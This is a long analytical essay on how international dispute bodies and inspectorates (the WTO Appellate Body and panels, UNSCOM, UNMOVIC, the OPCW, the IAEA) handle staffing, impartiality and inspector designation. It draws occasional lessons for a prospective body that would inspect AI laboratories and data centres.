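A manufacturer might sell a washing machine for $100 at home and sell three in the United States, for $90, $100 and $110. The average American price is $100, so on average there is no dumping. An official who uses zeroing subtracts each American price from the home price, gets gaps of $10, $0 and −$10, and counts the −$10 as zero. The gaps then add up to $10 on $300 of sales, a margin of 3.3 per cent, which is above the 2 per cent minimum for imposing a duty.

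USTR calls zeroing a "common-sense method". Supporters of zeroing argue that a machine sold at $110 does not help the American factory that lost a customer to the one sold at $90. Opponents reply that prices vary in any normal market, so zeroing leads to findings of dumping almost everywhere.

The Anti-Dumping Agreement does not mention zeroing. Under its rules for new investigations, officials compare average prices across "all comparable export transactions", and the Appellate Body held that officials who zero some sales have not counted them all. It first ruled this way against the European Union in 2001, then against the United States in 2004. It later forbade zeroing in the reviews that reset duties, where that phrase does not apply, arguing that dumping concerns a product as a whole.

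Three panels disagreed and found that the agreement allowed zeroing in these reviews. The Appellate Body reversed all three, and in the last case it told panels to follow its rulings. This history makes the American complaint a serious one, because another article of the Anti-Dumping Agreement requires a panel to accept a national authority's interpretation of a provision if it is one of several permissible ones. The three panels' agreement with the American reading is good evidence that a reasonable lawyer could reach it.

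Howse thinks the Appellate Body ignored this article because the judges could not reconcile it with the general rules for interpreting treaties, which they took to yield a single correct meaning. He thinks the MPIA's arbitrators did better in the frozen fries dispute, where they brought the article back into use. In 2009 one of the three judges in another zeroing case wrote, anonymously, that both sides had substantial arguments but that the debate had to end somewhere. That is a fair reason for a final court to stop reopening a question, but it does not answer the objection that the treaty required the judges to leave such questions to national authorities.

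The United States mostly complied. It gave up zeroing in ordinary investigations in 2007 and in reviews in 2012, but kept using it when an exporter seemed to be aiming low prices at particular buyers or regions. South Korea won a ruling against that remaining use in 2016, in a dispute over washing machines. A decade later, American officials reported in USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) that they had revoked the duties on the Korean machines and would "consult with interested parties" about the rest.

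Zeroing is one of six substantive errors USTR lists. Five of them limit the extra duties a government may put on dumped, subsidised or suddenly increasing imports, and the United States relies heavily on such duties. In *Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (2020), a contributor to the IELP Blog dismissed the whole report as "sophomoric" and argued that the United States lost so many cases because it often broke the rules.

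USTR counts 155 complaints against the United States, more than a quarter of all WTO disputes, and cites analyses in which up to about 90 per cent led to a finding against it. From this it calculates five to six defeats a year. That figure is right only if nearly all 155 complaints reached a ruling, but governments settle or drop many complaints. Even a 90 per cent loss rate would not show bias, because governments tend to bring cases they expect to win. Most respondents lose, and the United States has won most of the cases it brought.

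### Attempts at repair

In the autumn of 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, drafted a decision that addressed the American complaints. Besides starting the selection of judges automatically, as described earlier, it would have stopped judges from taking new cases in the last 60 days of their terms and let them finish a case only if they had held the hearing before their terms ended. It restated the 90-day limit, which could be extended only if the parties agreed. It also treated the meaning of domestic law as a question of fact, barred rulings on points that no party had raised, declared that WTO disputes create no precedent, and required adjudicators to apply the neglected article on anti-dumping.

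The United States rejected Walker's draft in December 2019. Its ambassador, Dennis Shea, wanted members to first discuss why the judges had felt free to break the existing rules. He had a point, since the draft largely repeated limits already in the treaty and, like the treaty, set no penalty for breaking them. However, the United States did not propose a penalty either.

Ministers promised in June 2022 to have a fully working dispute settlement system by 2024. Marco Molina, Guatemala's deputy ambassador, coordinated informal talks from February 2023. The United States circulated a paper that July with no proposals, according to Trade β Blog's *WTO reform talks from 2022* (2026). In February 2024 Molina produced a consolidated text that would have made panels faster and limited adjudicators to deciding what a case required. He left open what should replace the Appellate Body. A week later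 Guatemala reportedly dismissed him, and his talks ended. Usha Dwarka-Canabady of Mauritius led new talks from May, but members missed the 2024 deadline. They have come closer to agreement only on helping developing countries use the system.

Ministers did not seriously discuss judges at their conference in Yaoundé in March 2026. They were considering a one-page statement on general reform and a plan for further talks. The United States wanted to extend a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, but Brazil and Türkiye blocked an extension of the length it asked for. The United States then refused to endorse the reform text (Spisak 2026, *WTO reform after Yaoundé*). Borlini (2026), in *What the Failed WTO Meeting in Yaoundé Revealed About its Future*, concludes that members cannot agree even on what kind of dispute settlement is politically acceptable.

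The American position hardened between 2019 and 2026. In 2019, the United States asked why the judges had broken the rules. In April 2026, it told WTO members to reflect on "whether it is possible to achieve a reformed system" before any talks could be productive. In June, Third World Network reported, it suggested an agenda item on reform that did not simply call for restoring the Appellate Body. By November, when it blocked appointments to the body for the 102nd time, it was citing its 56 examples of overreach.

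In late October, according to the WTO, members discussed making panel reports final. Losing governments could then no longer block a report by appealing to a body that cannot hear the appeal, and members would adopt every panel report by reverse consensus. The director-general can already appoint panellists when the parties disagree, so no government could prevent a panel from being formed. But nobody would correct a panel's mistakes, and different panels might read the same clause in different ways. Such corrections can decide a case, as when the MPIA's arbitrators largely reversed the panel in the EU's patent dispute with China. The reform would also end the United States' ability to freeze a ruling, and the United States could block it because amending the dispute rules requires consensus.

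### Would the United States have spared a narrower court?

Overreach may not fully explain why the Appellate Body stopped working, and a court that kept within its limits might not have survived either. The United States says the judges began inventing obligations in 2000, but it kept taking part and grudgingly complying for 16 years before it refused to reappoint Seung Wha Chang. Administrations of both parties complained throughout, but none stopped all appointments until 2017.

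The security cases are a better test of whether the Appellate Body's conduct caused the American objections, because it never ruled on the national security exception. The panels that ruled in 2022 on American metal tariffs and on labels for goods from Hong Kong had no Appellate Body precedent on that exception to follow, yet the Biden administration rejected their rulings outright. It objected to any outside judgment on a security claim, and would have objected even to a court that kept to its mandate and met its deadlines.

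The tax credits are the subject of similar disputes over industrial policies that Washington now considers essential. If the Appellate Body had accepted zeroing, met its deadlines and said less, it would have spared the United States a series of defeats and removed the best American arguments against it. Other governments might then have isolated the United States more easily, and Chang would probably have had a second term. But the Appellate Body would still have had to rule on tariffs and subsidies that the United States was determined to keep, so a narrower mandate would probably only have delayed the confrontation.

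### Would another appointment rule have saved this one?

The consensus rule for appointing judges cannot alone explain why the Appellate Body stopped working, since the rule operated for two decades without emptying it. Taiwan briefly held up the appointment of a Chinese judge in 2007 and then gave way. A veto over judges is dangerous when the member using it is large enough to ignore other members' anger and would gain from having no Appellate Body.

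The United States stopped wanting an appeals court because of its grievances, but the other members lost theirs because a single member could block the appointment of judges. By 2022, more than 120 members were ready to fill the seats, and the American objection was enough to keep them empty. The Appellate Body would have gone on hearing appeals after 2019 if members could have appointed judges by majority vote, or if judges had stayed until someone replaced them.

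If the United States had not been able to disable the Appellate Body, it might have defied its rulings. Howse recalls that the European Union kept its restrictions on bananas and hormone-treated beef for years despite authorised retaliation, and that Antigua won the right to suspend American intellectual property rights in a dispute over internet gambling but never found a way to use it. Nobody thought then that the system was about to collapse.

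The United States might also have left the WTO, which any member can do on six months' notice. The House of Representatives voted heavily against leaving in 2000 and 2005, but President Trump threatened to leave in 2018. Its continued membership in 2026 is little evidence that it would have stayed, because it can now stop any panel ruling by appealing. Membership would be a greater burden if other governments could enforce those rulings.

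The nearest comparison is the International Court of Justice. The General Assembly and the Security Council elect its judges by majority vote, and permanent members have no veto in these elections. When the Court agreed to hear Nicaragua's case against American support for rebels, the United States withdrew from the proceedings and, in 1985, ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. It later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance with the ruling. But it stayed in the UN, and the Court kept working and has since heard other cases involving the United States. A WTO court with elected judges would probably also have survived, with the United States ignoring many of its rulings.

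A UN member may decline the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice and remain a member, but every WTO member must accept panels and appeals. A government that finds the WTO's appeals system unacceptable therefore has to disobey its rulings, disable it or leave the organization. Howse suggests another option, a new appeals tribunal with an opt-out. The United States could accept its jurisdiction case by case, or exclude some subjects, such as national security or certain disputes with China. He expects that such a tribunal would still gain authority if most members supported it, as the International Court of Justice has.

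Exempting the United States would restore the Appellate Body for other members, but China could demand the same exemption, and smaller exporters would then be bound by rulings that the two largest traders could decline. Many governments also still support consensus despite the harm it has done them. Before 2019, some lawyers suggested that members could fill the seats by a vote in the General Council, the WTO's main standing body, regardless of the dispute rules. The members did not try this. Trade β Blog reports that they still broadly agree on preserving consensus, which gives each of them a veto.

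## Whether it matters who drafts the findings and who employs the staff

Governments have fought hard over who decides disputes at the WTO, but those people get a great deal of help from staff. A panellist usually has another job and serves on one case, while the secretariat lawyers who assist the panel work on trade disputes all year. Inspectorates have a similar imbalance, because the officials who visit a site know far more about it than the governors who receive their report. A government that fears bias therefore has reason to ask who drafts the findings and who employs the staff.

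### The staff's fingerprints on panel reports

Pauwelyn and Pelc traced the anonymous Appellate Body dissent of 2019 to its likely author, and they used similar tools to find out who writes WTO panel reports. The WTO stopped publishing the names of the staff on each case in 2004, so their data end with dispute 302. From each report they kept the panel's legal reasoning and discarded the facts and the parties' arguments.

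Their first method compares the reports' wording. For each of more than 5,000 pairs, they divided the wording the two reports share by all the wording in either, which gives a score from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical texts). They then tested whether two reports are more alike when the same panellist or the same official worked on both. A shared official had about three times the effect of a shared panellist. Once they allowed for the subject of the disputes, only the effect of a shared official remained.

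Sharing an official has a clear but modest effect on how similar the wording of two reports is. The published coefficients imply a similarity score of about 0.047 for two reports under different WTO agreements with nobody in common. A shared official raises that to about 0.067, and a shared panellist to 0.048. Two anti-dumping reports with nobody in common score about 0.12, so the subject of a case affects the wording more than any individual does.

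The second method compares each report with other texts by the people who might have written it. Pauwelyn and Pelc collected at least two academic articles that each panellist or official had written alone, and profiled each person's use of common words and short strings of letters. A program then found the profile that best matched the report, and gave no answer when the match was too uncertain. They found enough articles to cover 23 disputes and ran four versions of the test on them. Of the 69 clear matches, 62 were to an official and seven to a panellist. As a check, they also tested reports against people who had no part in them, and the program wrongly named those people in 1.4 per cent of 1,248 trials.

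The sample contains only people who publish, so its panellists are disproportionately academics. Academics are probably more likely than diplomats to do their own drafting, so the staff's real share may be higher still. But officials who write articles on trade law probably use the idiom of panel reports. The authors removed official WTO terms to reduce this problem, though some of the idiom would have remained.

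Staff authorship was most evident in the most important cases. Where at least one outside government had declared a "systemic interest" in the dispute, the officials' authorship score was 0.23 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and the panellists' was 0.34 lower. Reports with higher staff authorship scores also tended to have more influence on later rulings, though that link was weaker. These results rest on about 40 observations, and the study makes no strong causal claim. Hard cases may both need more staff and attract more citations, which could explain the link.

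### Why governments gave the lawyers the pen

Panels had no legal staff before the 1980s. In 1981 a panel on Spain's treatment of imported soybean oil made such plain legal mistakes that even Spain, which had won, expressed concern, and the members rejected the report. They hired lawyers to advise the diplomats on panels rather than replacing the diplomats with professional judges.

In *Counterfactuals and Contingency in WTO Dispute Settlement History*, Pelc (2022) argues that governments meant the secretariat's lawyers to serve them rather than the panellists. Panellists who were diplomats would stay sensitive to governments' interests, and the lawyers would stop them from making blunders. The legal staff grew from three in the 1980s to more than 90. The United States also pressed for a separate division to handle the cases it cared about most, those on anti-dumping and similar duties. It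 therefore helped to build the system that an American trade representative later called "unwieldy and bureaucratic".

WTO officials now take part in every stage of a dispute. Pauwelyn and Pelc, in *Who Guards the “Guardians of the System”?*, explain that officials propose panellists and advise the director-general on the choice when the parties cannot agree, as happens in more than two thirds of disputes. Officials also approve any extra days for which panellists want payment. Before the panellists first meet, officials send them an "issues paper" that summarises the arguments, identifies the questions to decide and cites the relevant past rulings. The parties never see it. Officials draft the questions for hearings, sit in on the deliberations and normally write the first draft of the ruling. The WTO's guidance allows a panellist 34.5 working days per case, including three to five for reviewing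 drafts, although the average case lasts 454 days.

This arrangement reverses the usual relation between a judge and a clerk, since a panellist who hopes for another case has a reason not to annoy the staff. It can also harm the parties. In the dispute over Australia's plain packaging for cigarettes, the panel attached an appendix of more than 150 pages with technical objections to the complainants' evidence. Australia had not raised those objections, and the complainants had no chance to answer them. Honduras blamed a "ghost expert", apparently a WTO economist, and the Appellate Body held that the panel had violated due process.

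The Appellate Body had a similar problem. Its staff director had served since 2006, longer than any judge could, and reportedly read and revised every issues paper and draft. In December 2019 the body's chair called for his resignation and accused him of steering judges towards rulings that matched his own views.

### What the defenders of the staff reply

Pieter Jan Kuijper, a former director of the WTO's Legal Affairs Division, wrote in *Some Remarks on “Who writes the Rulings of the World Trade Organization?”* (2019) that everyone in the field already knew staff drafted much of the text. He thought Pauwelyn and Pelc had compared the WTO with too few courts. The highest courts of many European countries rely on anonymous civil servants, and nobody finds it strange. However, judges on those courts are full-time and often more experienced than their assistants, so the two groups are better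 matched. Kuijper therefore proposed making the WTO's judges full-time and paying them properly, while leaving the staff as they are.

Kuijper also explained why the negotiators did not let each Appellate Body member bring a personal clerk. Members would have chosen clerks from their own countries with the same legal training, which would have entrenched the legal habits of the United States, the EU and China, which always had a seat. Neutral staff from Japan or Latin America could bring in other traditions.

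Another answer, *Are the Fingerprints of WTO Staff on Panel Rulings a Problem?*, appeared in the same journal as the text analysis. It argues that writing habits reveal style but not whose ideas a ruling contains or how officials and panellists argued in private. Marceau and Venkataraman (2022), in *Unmasking the Phantom of the Opera*, add that staff lawyers must carry out a panel's instructions even when they disagree. Marceau worked in the secretariat, so she knows the practice and has a stake in defending it. She and Venkataraman report that in several disputes when the secretariat was short of lawyers, it suggested going ahead without them, and the governments preferred to wait every time.

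Disputes under trade agreements outside the WTO show the problems of working without such a staff. Claussen's *Old & New Dispute Secretariats* (2022) describes two panellists in a case between the EU and South Korea who had to build their support system "from scratch". In a case the United States brought against Guatemala, an office in Guatemala's own economy ministry administered the proceedings, and the panel found that the office had contributed to delays and discrepancies. Interest in borrowing the WTO's lawyers for such cases has since grown. In *Essays in Honour of Valerie Hughes* (2026), Falls calls the WTO secretariat "undoubtedly the most experienced institution" for administering trade disputes.

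Both sides can be right about the facts. Pauwelyn and Pelc accept that drafting a ruling is different from deciding it, and their method cannot measure how much the two differ. But wording matters where later panels follow earlier ones. *A Few Thoughts on the Role of the WTO/AB Secretariats* (2019) accepts this and replies that a panel's phrases were already shaping trade law in the 1950s, before the staff lawyers arrived. That shows that diplomats could write influential rulings too, but not that a government should be indifferent to who writes them now.

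The long dispute over zeroing suggests a practical safeguard, which is to have separate staffs for the first ruling and the appeal. Kuijper cites the dispute as evidence that staff do not just repeat old rulings, because panels kept defending the method after the Appellate Body had condemned it. The panels and the Appellate Body had separate staffs, and the lawyers who advised the panels did not answer to the director who protected the Appellate Body's case law. If one team had drafted for both stages, officials might have ended up checking their own work on appeal. An AI body that lets a laboratory or government contest an inspection report would face the same risk if the inspectors also advised the reviewers.

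Pauwelyn and Pelc suggest showing issues papers to the members, once again naming the officials who work on each case, and limiting how long anyone may advise panels, perhaps to eight years. They doubt that the full-time judges Kuijper proposes would be politically acceptable, because governments like having diplomats on panels.

### Borrowed inspectors in Iraq

An official who drafts a text can slant it, and an inspector on a government's payroll can also pass secrets to that government. The United Nations tried two ways of employing inspectors in Iraq. Both groups of inspectors had nearly the same task and the same right to go anywhere at any time. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles there from 1991 to 1998. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) replaced it in December 1999 and carried out inspections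 from November 2002 to March 2003.

UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* compares the two. The main differences were these:

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters staff | Governments lent and paid almost all of them | The UN employed them on fixed-term contracts |
| Inspectors for each mission | Governments sent them | The UN hired them for short periods from a trained roster of people from more than 50 countries |
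| Training | Three days for chief inspectors, none for the others | Several weeks for everyone |
| Equipment | Mostly on loan from governments | Mostly its own |
| Analysis | The inspectors did it themselves | A separate division did it |

Borrowing staff had advantages. UNSCOM began without an approved budget or proper posts, yet its first team reached Iraq within two months. In the early years many governments sent their best experts, though the quality fell later. Few people had produced biological weapons in bulk, and they came from a handful of countries. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons and gathered enough evidence to make Iraq admit parts of its biological programme. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, UNSCOM and the IAEA together uncovered programmes well beyond what outside intelligence agencies had suspected.

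The problem became public in early 1999. UNSCOM had asked for help intercepting the coded radio traffic of Iraqi security services, which it believed were hiding weapons, and the Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed the equipment. According to a report republished by the Global Policy Forum, Scott Ritter, an American former chief inspector, said the UN ran the operation until the spring of 1998, when Washington pressed British and Israeli intelligence to stop supporting it and took it over. UNSCOM's former chairman, Rolf Ekéus, also said the UN had been in charge. American officials then passed the parts of the intercepts relevant to disarmament to UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his deputy, Charles Duelfer, and kept the rest. Duelfer said in Yale-UN Oral History's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000) that he was on secondment from the US State Department.

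A second operation was worse because UNSCOM did not know about it. In 1996 American technicians installed a system to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites to its Baghdad office, and hid antennas in it to pick up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders (Arms Control Association, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). Gellman (1999) broke the story in the Washington Post, in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.*, using classified documents and unnamed American officials. The White House would not discuss whether UNSCOM had been told, and its spokesman said that everything the United States did was to support the inspections (CBS News, *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*).

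Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying and had barred Americans for a time. The revelations proved it partly right, and an inspectorate cannot easily answer later accusations once one has proved true. The case also shows that financial independence offers limited protection. From 1996 UNSCOM received a share of Iraq's oil revenue and no longer depended on donations, yet the hidden antennas were installed that same year. It remained vulnerable because it used equipment and technicians supplied by others.

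### What UN contracts changed

Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led UNMOVIC, wanted staff who owed complete allegiance to the UN. His organisational plan (United Nations, 2000) placed them under Article 100 of the UN Charter. Former UNSCOM staff had to compete for posts like everyone else. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professionals had already left, and UNMOVIC kept roughly a third of the experienced people. It therefore lost knowledge, and new inspectors had to learn the history of each site.

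UNMOVIC concluded that its broad mix of nationalities made it impossible for Iraq to accuse every team of a hidden agenda. This was its own assessment, but no scandal like UNSCOM's followed. Its findings also held up. By March 2003 it had found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons, and it refused to say that Iraq had any. The American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, eventually under Duelfer, found none either.

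The new contracts did less to get inspectors into Iraq. UNMOVIC's staffing plan went to the Security Council in April 2000, and Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, said that month that inspectors would not return, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan*. They returned in November 2002, when an American invasion looked likely. Reliable staff also did not persuade the United States, the strongest member state. The inspectors did not give it the answer it expected, and it invaded before they had finished.

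Some national influence remained. UNSCOM and UNMOVIC each had an advisory group of commissioners who sat as individuals, but UNMOVIC admits that they tended to express their countries' views. It considers this useful because it gave the permanent members an informal place to comment on inspections. UNMOVIC also made a few exceptions to its hiring rule and borrowed specialists from governments. These included communications staff, who were probably the riskiest to borrow, given what American technicians had done to UNSCOM's video link.

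Comparing UNSCOM with UNMOVIC can't isolate the effect of UN contracts, because the Security Council changed the contracts, training and equipment at the same time. UNMOVIC also had more than two years to prepare and inspected for less than four months, when there was little left to find. There is better evidence of the harm that borrowed staff and equipment did to UNSCOM than of how much UN contracts achieved by themselves.

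### Dismissing a director-general

An official on an international contract can still lose the job. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2000 the members unanimously reappointed him for a term ending in 2005. Early in 2002 the United States asked for his removal, accusing him of mismanaging the organisation's money, behaving confrontationally and seeking inappropriate roles for the OPCW. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there and weakened the case for war.

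The American motion of no confidence failed in the Executive Council in March, with 17 votes in favour, five against and 18 abstentions. Washington then took the matter to a special session of all the members, who knew that the OPCW depended on American dues for about a fifth of its budget. In April they dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. Because abstentions did not count, about a third of the members were enough to remove a director-general whom the whole membership had supported two years before.

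Bustani went to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff cases for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no power to review the decision. The tribunal disagreed and set the dismissal aside in Judgment 2232 of July 2003. It reasoned that a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head, but gives no protection if the members can end it whenever they like. In its view, they could dismiss a director-general only for serious cause and after giving him a proper chance to reply. The tribunal awarded Bustani his lost pay and €50,000 for moral injury.

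He had not asked for his job back, and an Argentine diplomat already held it. The American officials whom the UN dismissed in the 1950s likewise won compensation but did not get their posts back. The judgment made such a dismissal more expensive but still possible, and the money came from the organisation's budget, to which every member contributes. A treaty could deter governments more by listing the grounds for removal and requiring an independent panel to find that one has been met before any vote.

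Ordinary OPCW staff are insecure in a different way. In 1999 the members made it a "non-career" organisation and limited service, with some exceptions, to seven years. This resembles the eight-year limit that Pauwelyn and Pelc suggest for the WTO's lawyers, and it prevents anyone from becoming as entrenched as the Appellate Body's staff director. It also makes inspectors think about their next job, which may be in a government. If people leave at an even rate, the organisation replaces about a seventh of its staff each year, although UNMOVIC found that inspectors take a long time to learn the history of what they inspect.

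### The inspectors who disagreed about Douma

The most damaging dispute over an inspection report in recent years came from inside the OPCW. On 7 April 2018, during the Syrian civil war, dozens of people died in the rebel-held town of Douma. The United States, Britain and France blamed a chemical attack by the Syrian government and bombed Syrian sites a week later, before OPCW inspectors had reached the scene. Russia and Syria said rebels had staged the attack. In March 2019, the OPCW's fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon. Its mandate did not allow it to name the culprit.

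Leaks followed within weeks. Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer who had studied the two gas cylinders found at the site, thought it more probable that someone had placed them by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them. The published report left out his assessment. Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had worked on the mission, protested that managers had rewritten an early draft to overstate the evidence for chlorine. Leaked notes showed that toxicologists the team consulted in June 2018 did not think chlorine explained how fast the victims had collapsed. The journalist Jonathan Steele reported one inspector's account that American officials had told the drafters at a headquarters meeting that Syria was responsible. If that happened as described, it was the kind of contact that rules on international civil servants exist to prevent.

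The OPCW defended its report. An internal inquiry, published in February 2020, found that both men had broken confidentiality rules. It said that Henderson had assisted the mission but was not a member of it, which he disputes, and that Whelan had left in August 2018, before most of the analysis took place. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, said neither man was a whistleblower and they could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. Outside engineers the mission consulted had concluded that the damage was consistent with cylinders falling from the air.

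Later evidence favours the OPCW on the central question. Its members had voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let it identify attackers, and a separate team investigated Douma again. In January 2023 that team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people it could name. It examined and rejected the claim that rebels had staged the scene. Its toxicologists thought that very high concentrations of chlorine could explain the rapid deaths. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, medical workers from Douma told Agence France-Presse that its officials had pressed them to deny the attack.

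The organisation was damaged even though it was right. The dissenting inspectors had no accepted way to record their disagreement, so it came out through leaks, which Russia used at the Security Council for years. In October 2020 Russia invited Bustani to speak there in support of the inspectors, and other members voted to stop him. A report with a signed minority annex and a reply from the majority would also have given Russia something to quote, but other governments could have seen at once what the disagreement was about and how strong the evidence was on each side.

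An AI inspectorate should expect similar disputes, since two competent engineers can easily disagree about whether a cluster's records show a forbidden training run. The OPCW's tenure rule may have made its own dispute harder to settle, because when staff leave mid-investigation, it is plausible both that managers changed their work and that the departed staff never saw all the evidence.

### Do people favour their own country?

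Measuring how often nationality affects judgment requires many cases. Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, examined the votes of the Court's judges since it began work in 1946. Judges voted for their own country about 90 per cent of the time, but for a given side only about half the time when their own country was not a party. They also tended to favour countries about as rich as their own and, less clearly, countries with a similar political system.

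The figure of 90 per cent overstates the effect of loyalty. A country with no judge on the bench may appoint one for its case, and it picks someone likely to agree with it. A judge who has spent a career in a country's legal system may also find that government's legal argument persuasive. In either case, a rival government still has reason to distrust the vote.

The effect of a partial judge depends mostly on the size of the bench. Suppose one judge supports their home country nine times in ten, and every other judge is equally likely to vote either way. That country wins 70 per cent of the time on a panel of three and about 58 per cent on a bench of fifteen. Real judges hear the same arguments and tend to agree, so the true effect is usually smaller, and at the International Court of Justice a national judge on the other side often cancels it out. A three-person team deciding whether a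 data centre broke the rules would have neither a large bench nor an opposing national judge to limit the effect.

Erik Voeten (2008), in *The Impartiality of International Judges*, reached a more encouraging result for the European Court of Human Rights. He used dissents to compare judges who disagreed on the same case, and found no systematic bias towards culturally similar or allied countries. Some evidence suggested that judges with insecure careers were more likely to side with their own governments. Judges from formerly socialist countries were more likely than others to rule against their own governments. The strongest pattern was that judges differed in how far they deferred to governments in general.

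This method cannot detect differences between judges when a judgment is unanimous. Pauwelyn and Pelc cite Voeten's finding that 53 per cent of the Court's most important judgments had at least one minority opinion, compared with 6 per cent of the least important. The method therefore works best on the cases governments care about most. The result on careers supports the single terms the Court adopted in 2010.

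At the WTO, at least one of the three judges came from a disputing country in 48 per cent of Appellate Body cases. Pauwelyn and Pelc report from related work that having such a judge made a dissent significantly more likely. The 2019 dissent, probably the American judge's, fits this pattern. It favoured the American side, and American officials cited it nearly 30 times at the next meeting of the Dispute Settlement Body. This doesn't show that the judge gave in to pressure, but a government could still use the opinion as though an independent court had endorsed its position.

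The best evidence on whether international officials favour their home countries comes from the EU budget. In *Towards the Greater Good?* (2018), Kai Gehring and Stephan Schneider found that a country's share of the budget rose by about one percentage point, or some €850 million a year, while its national was agriculture commissioner. This happened even though commissioners swear to act for the Union as a whole and governments may not instruct them. The shares had not been rising beforehand, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation. The finding may apply less to inspectors, who are not politicians and have no budget to distribute.

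Governments think that staff posts are worth having. *Who Runs the International System?* (Novosad and Werker, 2019) records the nationality of the UN secretariat's most senior officials over 60 years. Small, rich democracies such as the Nordic countries held far more of these posts than their size would suggest, and countries that spent more on diplomacy did better at securing them. Because the study covers only who held the posts, it cannot show what these officials did for their countries.

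Inspectors are much harder to study because the IAEA keeps inspection records confidential. The WTO has also stopped publishing the names of the officials who assist its panels, so outsiders could not repeat Pauwelyn and Pelc's test on recent cases. An AI body could make such research easier by recording who inspected each site and who drafted each report, then opening the records to independent researchers after a few years. The inspected government would already know the inspectors' names.

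## Whether an inspected state should be able to refuse inspectors

The IAEA needs a government's approval for each inspector it sends to that country. This procedure, called designation, lets a government keep out officials it suspects of spying, but also those most likely to find violations. In September 2023, Iran used it to bar some of the Agency's best enrichment specialists. Less than two years later, inspectors lost access to nearly everything in Iran, but mostly for other reasons.

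### How designation works

The IAEA's Statute only requires the Agency to consult a state about the inspectors it sends there, but the inspection rules that the Agency circulated in 1960 already allowed a state to object to an inspector at any time. The Director General then had to propose someone else.

The right carried over into INFCIRC/153, the model agreement the IAEA has used since the early 1970s with countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. The Director General sends the state each proposed inspector's name, qualifications, nationality and grade, and the state has 30 days to reply. The Director General may designate only people the state has accepted, so a government can block an inspector by not answering. The state can also reject an inspector without giving a reason, even one who has already worked in the country for years. In that case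 the Agency withdraws the designation and proposes alternatives, whom the state may also refuse.

If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board "with a view to appropriate action". The agreement does not specify how many refusals are too many, what action is appropriate or how soon the Board must take it. The Agency must send the state the inspectors' names before a routine inspection, at least 24 hours ahead for plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and generally a week ahead elsewhere. Nothing in the agreement prevents a government from objecting to an inspector after seeing the list.

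Governments wanted the power to refuse inspectors mainly to protect secrets. The treaty obliges only states without nuclear weapons to open all their nuclear plants to inspection. West Germany and Japan were building industries that competed with American and British ones, and they feared that inspectors from the nuclear powers would carry designs home. The model agreement also requires the Agency to protect industrial secrets, and it lets a state insist that inspectors read sensitive designs on its premises instead of receiving copies.

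Diplomacy also offered a precedent. A host country may expel a foreign diplomat without explanation, and governments saw no reason to give inspectors a stronger right to stay. But an embassy can usually manage without one diplomat, and a host rarely gains much by choosing which one to expel. An inspectorate depends on a few people who know what to look for, and the host may know who they are and could weaken inspections by refusing them.

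A state's power to refuse IAEA inspectors is narrower than the power the UN's founders rejected in 1945, which would have given governments a say over the hiring of their own nationals. A state can prevent a particular person from inspecting it, but it cannot stop the IAEA from employing that person.

### The stricter rule for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW enforces, keeps a state's right to refuse inspectors but limits when the state can use it. The rules are in its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

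| | IAEA model agreement | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| State does not reply within 30 days | Inspector not accepted | Inspector accepted |
| State objects to an inspector it has already accepted | Agency withdraws the inspector at once | Objection takes effect after 30 days |
| State objects after notice of an inspection | Allowed | Not allowed for that inspection |
| How many inspectors it must accept | No minimum | Enough for the OPCW to rotate them |
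| Visas | "As quickly as possible" | Within 30 days, valid for at least two years |
| Too many refusals | Director General may go to the Board | Director General must go to the Executive Council |

The ban on objecting after notice is the most useful difference. Chemical inspectors normally arrive within days of the notice, so once a government with something to hide sees who is on the team, it cannot have an expert it fears removed in time.

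However, the convention lets a government object to inspectors without giving a reason, so it could refuse every American on the list in advance. The only checks are the duty to accept enough inspectors and the referral to the Executive Council, which is made up of governments and has no prescribed remedy.

In 1997 the IAEA made it harder for states to keep inspectors out with its model Additional Protocol, an optional extra agreement. Under it, a state that does not reject an inspector within three months has accepted them, and visas must be valid for at least a year. But the state can withdraw its acceptance at any time. Iran applied the protocol for some years without ratifying it and stopped in February 2021.

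### Iran's refusals before the war

Iran, whose safeguards agreement has been in force since 1974, has repeatedly objected to inspectors. In January 2007, a month after the Security Council first imposed sanctions on it, Iran barred 38 of them. The Agency said it still had enough inspectors. In 2010 Iran barred two more, accusing them of writing an untruthful report and leaking it, and the Agency defended both the report and the inspectors. In 2019 Iran withdrew an inspector's accreditation after an explosives detector sounded an alarm at the gate of its Natanz enrichment plant.

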